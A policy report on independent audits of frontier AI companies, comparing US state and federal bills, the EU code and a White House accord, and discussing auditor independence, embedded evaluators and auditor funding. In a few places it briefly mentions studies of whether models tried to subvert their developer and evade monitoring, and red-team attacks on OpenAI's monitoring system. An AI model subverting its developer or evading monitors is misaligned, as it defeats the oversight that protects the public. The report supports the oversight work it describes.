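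The override of state law would take effect on enactment, but the federal compliance audits would begin up to a year later. Some companies could therefore go months without state disclosure duties before the federal ones applied. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue for penalties, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority.

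Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). By early September 2026, LegiScan had recorded no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. The bill faces the same January 2027 deadline as the VET AI Act.

Obernolte argues that the bill focuses on the largest developers and the most advanced models without undermining American innovation. Reuters reported that OpenAI called in September for mandatory national safety rules, a position that supports the bill's general aim but doesn't endorse every clause. Newsom, by contrast, wants California's policy to be the national baseline.

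### Europe's code and the White House accord

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the code's risk assessment, or if the company searches early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

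Both exceptions are understandable, because testing every minor model would waste the time of scarce experts, and a company can't hire evaluators if none are available. But the company makes the first judgment about whether its new model is equally safe, and a shortage of evaluators could exempt the models that most need checking. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act itself requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can fine those that don't.

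In the United States, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The three measures could work well together if the auditor can report problems to directors who are willing to act. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that falsely told customers it had passed such an audit might still face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission.

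| Measure | Duty | What outsiders examine | Timing | Who sees the result | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit | Compliance with Section 10 and the company's own framework | From 2028 | Redacted report for the state and the public | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No audit | Whatever the company chooses to have examined | No audit date | The company's own account is public | Penalties for breaking disclosure duties |
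| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No audit; rules for auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law, if a company wants an audit | IVO criteria due by May 2027 | The state and legislature get IVOs' annual reports on their methods | An IVO can lose its status |
| California's November proposals | Independent testing and verification | Compliance with state standards | Throughout a model's life, if enacted | Not settled | Include emergency shutdown |
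| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Annual audit | Compliance with the company's framework | Within a year of enactment | Redacted report for the public, probably a full one for the Under Secretary | Up to $1 million a day per violation |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Continuing assessment | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | At least every six months | Full report for the Under Secretary, redacted one for the public | Up to $1 million a day per violation |
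| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions | Systemic risks from the model | For new models that need it | The EU's AI Office | None for not signing; fines under the AI Act |
| White House accord | Voluntary audit | The company's internal controls | No legal deadline | No legal duty to publish | None |

### Cost, conflicting rules and acting too early

Cost is a weak objection to audits for the companies these laws cover, and the limited time of qualified auditors is a bigger constraint. At the upper end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost 0.12% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the Illinois threshold. A company that just meets the federal bill's highest tier spends an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, and a $5 million assessment would add 0.15% to that.

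The thresholds that exempt small companies from the Illinois and federal audits would also exempt a start-up that spent $2 billion on a dangerous model before it had any revenue.

Companies have a better argument when they object to conflicting state rules. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents a uniform national standard as the remedy. If several states required separate audits, the same few experts could spend their time rewriting similar reports instead of looking for dangers.

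The conflict is limited for now because only Illinois requires an audit and the three state laws share a template. To avoid duplication, Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of its own requirements if the federal requirements are equivalent and include independent audits. California's agency must likewise let auditors reuse suitable work where practicable. Congress could build on these provisions by setting a minimum national standard and letting states go further, but companies would still face some differences between states.

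The objection that audit duties are premature is strongest against the federal bill's IVO assessments, because experts don't agree on how to measure catastrophic risk and there are few experienced auditors. A compliance audit is much easier because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing how to measure catastrophic risk. Illinois has also given companies until 2028 to prepare.

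The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to do the work, so that the requirement doesn't start too early. But the bill sets a deadline only for writing the licensing rules, not for issuing the first licence. An Under Secretary who never found a good enough applicant could therefore postpone these assessments indefinitely, while the override kept states from requiring their own.

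## Who should audit, who should pay, and who checks the auditors?

Most audit laws and bills let a company choose and pay its own auditor. That gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, and rules that bar auditors from owning shares in the company don't remove it. The best evidence for a remedy comes from a trial with factories in India, where auditors became far more honest once someone other than the factory chose them, paid them and checked their work. Frontier AI has too few qualified assessors to adopt that whole system now, but it could adopt parts of it.

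### What the independence clauses forbid

New York City's rule under Local Law 144 disqualifies an auditor who was ever involved in using, developing or distributing the hiring tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The AI Civil Rights Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would set similar limits and also ban "reasonably foreseeable" future financial interests.

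Illinois's SB 315 is less detailed. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have relevant competence and share no financial interest with the developer, according to a summary in The Korea Times by two founders of an AI assurance company. California's AB 1405 has the strictest rules on auditors' earlier work, according to Mondaq.

| Measure | Earlier work | Financial ties | Cooling-off period | The audit fee |
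|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | No past role in using, developing or distributing the tool | No direct or material indirect interest during the audit | None | Allowed by implication |
| AI Civil Rights Act (bill) | No past role in using, developing, offering, licensing or deploying the algorithm | The same, plus foreseeable future interests | None | Expressly allowed |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No specific bar | No shared financial interest | None | Allowed by implication |
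| California, AB 1405 | Auditors may not evaluate their own work | No interest likely to impair objectivity | 12 months for staff who were responsible for the subject at the auditee | Allowed by implication |

The Senate bill and New York's rule ban auditors from working for or investing in the company they audit, but only while the audit is under way. An auditor could sign a favourable report and start work at the company days later. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act limits such moves for financial audits. If a company's new finance chief worked on its audit in the past year, the audit firm generally has to give up the client.

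The bill also defines an auditor as an individual. A consultancy could therefore earn $50 million a year building software for a developer while one of its employees, who had no part in that work, audited the developer's algorithm. The employee might still fail the test for indirect financial interests, but a rule that covered the whole firm would be much clearer.

All four measures allow the fee, because otherwise somebody else would have to pay for the audit. The Senate bill's employment rule exempts a contract to do the audit, and its financial rule exempts "routine payment for the auditing services". The payment exemption probably also covers the prospect of next year's fee, which is the main thing an auditor could lose by writing a critical report.

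### How a fee bends a judgment

Credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are the usual cautionary example. As Scholl recounts in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. Government certification of the agencies didn't help much, because an agency that refused business lost market share at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten its survival.

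An auditor paid by the company it audits can have a financial reason to be lenient, even if nobody takes a bribe. If an AI auditor charges $600,000 a year and expects to keep a satisfied client for five years, a critical first report could cost it the next four fees, or $2.4 million. A lenient report costs it nothing unless somebody discovers what it missed. With a 5% chance of discovery and a $10 million penalty, the expected cost is only $500,000. According to Scholl, accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined $745,000. A penalty of that size would reduce the expected cost to about $37,000.

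The need for access can influence auditors just as money can. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, said evaluators had told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. METR took no fee for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

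### The trial in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required certain polluting factories to have environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules for two years:

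- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other technicians went back and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly on plants under the new one, so a lack of skill wasn't the main problem.

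Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The researchers achieved this modest improvement by changing only the auditors' incentives.

The repeat measurements would have been hard to evade, because with a random 20% check, an auditor who falsified ten readings would have about an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. However, the trial introduced these checks together with random assignment and central payment, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

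These results should transfer best to bias audits of hiring tools. Many employers need these audits, several firms can do them, and a second auditor with the same data should get the same impact ratio. New York City could assign auditors from a list, collect the fees itself and recalculate a fifth of the ratios.

Gujarat's approach is harder to apply to frontier audits. A second team can rerun a sample of tests, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a company's safety staff have enough power. Random assignment would also be of limited use because there are only a handful of developers and very few assessors. The Gujarat regulator could order a factory to close, which gave owners a reason to respond to an honest report. In Illinois, an unfavorable report isn't a violation by itself.

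### The promise of employee-like access

AI companies have themselves proposed embedded evaluators as a way to solve the problem of access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outsiders work inside the company and publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise, and his company said assessors should have "editorial independence".

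Both companies were less generous in private negotiations, according to Reuters. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October the companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened.

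Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, although it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to be able to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. In June, however, its communications and legal team had to approve a post about GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026).

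Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

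Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

On 5 November, METR published its first major assessment under this arrangement, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could help competitors. METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

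This improves on needing a company's approval, because readers know what kind of evidence is missing and whether the findings depend on it. But they still have to trust METR's judgment, and no other assessor can check its reasoning from the public report. An oversight body with access to the unredacted version would partly fix this.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

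| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer, whether they tried, and whether monitoring would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a broader study of monitoring not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only internally |
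| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

These projects are useful. METR's *Updates* reports that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities when they spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system. But none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out, and that is the central question in an Illinois audit. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, because it mainly informs the company.

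The assessors also have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of them seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would discourage anyone who wanted to report a problem quietly.

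Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns what its employees have been saying.

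OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as "deep" and said it covered the tools and models most important for the safety claims under review.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

These limits looked more worrying after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

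In posts that appear in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

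OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said they had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, but did not specify it. They denied that the firings had anything to do with the researchers raising safety concerns and said they remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

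These public statements don't show who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons to keep an employment case private. But an employee who sees a colleague fired after working with auditors, without a clear public explanation, will probably say less to the next auditor. An audit agreement should therefore define what staff may disclose, guarantee private interviews and provide for outside review of any dismissal connected with the audit. METR proposed private staff interviews the day before Anthropic announced its agreement.

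### Too few assessors, and who funds them

No register lists the people qualified to audit a frontier developer, so there is no reliable count of them. The specialist organisations are small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If METR placed six people in each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, it would need 36 people, more than 70% of its staff.

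METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it still struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. An experienced assessor needs many of the same skills as AI companies' own researchers. Money is no longer METR's main constraint, as it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

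METR says it takes no payment for its assessments and no funding from AI companies or their executives. It accepts model access and free computing credits from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties should be disclosed even if no payment is involved.

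Larger firms have different conflicts of interest. Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture directly for evaluations by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it could earn money by installing the models it evaluates. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. It wants pooled or government funding in the long term.

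An assessor can also hope that the company it assesses will buy it. According to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. A rule on future interests should cover the possibility of such a sale.

More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for minimum conditions under which AI companies don't own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, and payment doesn't depend on the findings. The last condition still permits an ordinary fee, so it wouldn't stop a company from hiring a more agreeable evaluator the following year.

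### Who could check the auditors

Accreditation could exclude incompetent auditors, but the Illinois act doesn't require it. From 2029, California's AB 1405 will make auditors register if they audit controls needed to comply with state law. They must submit their qualifications and procedures, keep records for ten years and follow rules on what to report. The state can remove auditors from the register if they break these rules. Registration gives clients more information, but a registered auditor could still be poor at finding dangerous behaviour. An accreditor should give applicants a model with planted faults and see how many they find.

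Someone also has to inspect the finished audits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, does this for audits of US-listed companies. It registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects a selection of their work and can fine or ban them. Compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers fund it, so an audit firm that dislikes an inspection can't cut off the board's funding.

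The board's staff reported that 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 had at least one serious deficiency, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these were experienced firms applying mature standards, and an auditor of frontier AI models using new methods is unlikely to do better if no one checks its work.

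Pooled funding would weaken the link between a favourable report and the auditor's next fee. A 0.1% levy on five developers with $20 billion of revenue each would raise $100 million a year. The pool's managers would have to choose the auditors, because a company that could still choose its own would keep most of its influence over them. If companies controlled the pool's board, the conflict of interest would return. Tax funding avoids that problem, but a new government could end it after an election.

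If auditors were liable for careless work, a lenient report could cost them more money, but only up to what they can pay. An audit firm worth $10 million that misses a danger causing $1 billion of damage can lose at most 1% of that sum. Insurers can have a stronger incentive to find faults because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. An insurance investigator opened what became Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894, when electrical faults were burning down buildings, according to an article in The Korea Times. However, no insurer could cover the worst AI disasters.

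Government testers don't depend on fees from the companies they test, and they can give officials independent results to compare with an auditor's. Britain's AI Security Institute has found behaviour in OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own tests didn't reveal. But the institute's access to unreleased models has relied on agreements with developers, and a government may want to avoid embarrassing a national champion. Government testers could do the most good by repeating a random sample of private auditors' tests, as the technicians did in Gujarat, with a legal right to the same access as the auditors.

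Strong rules could make auditors more timid in another way. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum. An oversight body should therefore check whether auditors completed the required steps and whether they followed up surprising evidence.

### Can a market in auditors work?

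Independent verification organizations, or IVOs, are private auditors meant to serve a public purpose. Gillian Hadfield, an adviser on California's AI rules, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an influential version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the outcomes they wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and companies would have to hire one. Competition would encourage the regulators to invent better and cheaper methods than a government agency could.

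Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a policy non-profit that helped draft the FRONTIER Act. He argues that IVOs can separate technical facts from political choices, and he told CNBC that government oversight is essential because evaluators that depend on large AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

Scholl doubts that a licence can protect either the facts or the auditors. Political disputes over vaccines continued even though the evidence showed they were safe. He expects independent verification organisations (IVOs) to do the minimum the government allows and compete on speed and price, because developers and some customers will want light oversight. He also criticises Fathom's proposal for giving developers partial protection from liability without letting an IVO impose meaningful penalties.

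Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the laws that followed. California's SB 813 gives an audited developer only modest help in court. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to use an IVO, which would report directly to the government and could trigger an order to suspend a model. But the developer would still hire the IVO, so Scholl's main objection about incentives stands.

The threat of losing a licence is also weak when failures are rare. If a strict IVO's clients have a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a lenient one's have a 1% chance, then after five years the strict IVO has a 99.5% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 95% chance. A government that judged them by outcomes would usually see no difference, even though one had allowed ten times the risk. To distinguish them reliably, it has to recheck their work.

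Scholl argues that assigning IVOs at random would stop developers from shopping for lenient ones but destroy the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. The Gujarat trial suggests a way around this, because auditors there could earn more for accuracy even though the factories didn't choose them. A government could assign an IVO to each developer for three years, repeat a sample of its tests, and give more work to the IVOs whose results were confirmed. It should reward accuracy rather than the number of faults found, or IVOs would have a reason to exaggerate. That system will take years to build because there are so few assessors, but officials could begin by choosing the auditor from those available and paying it from a levy.
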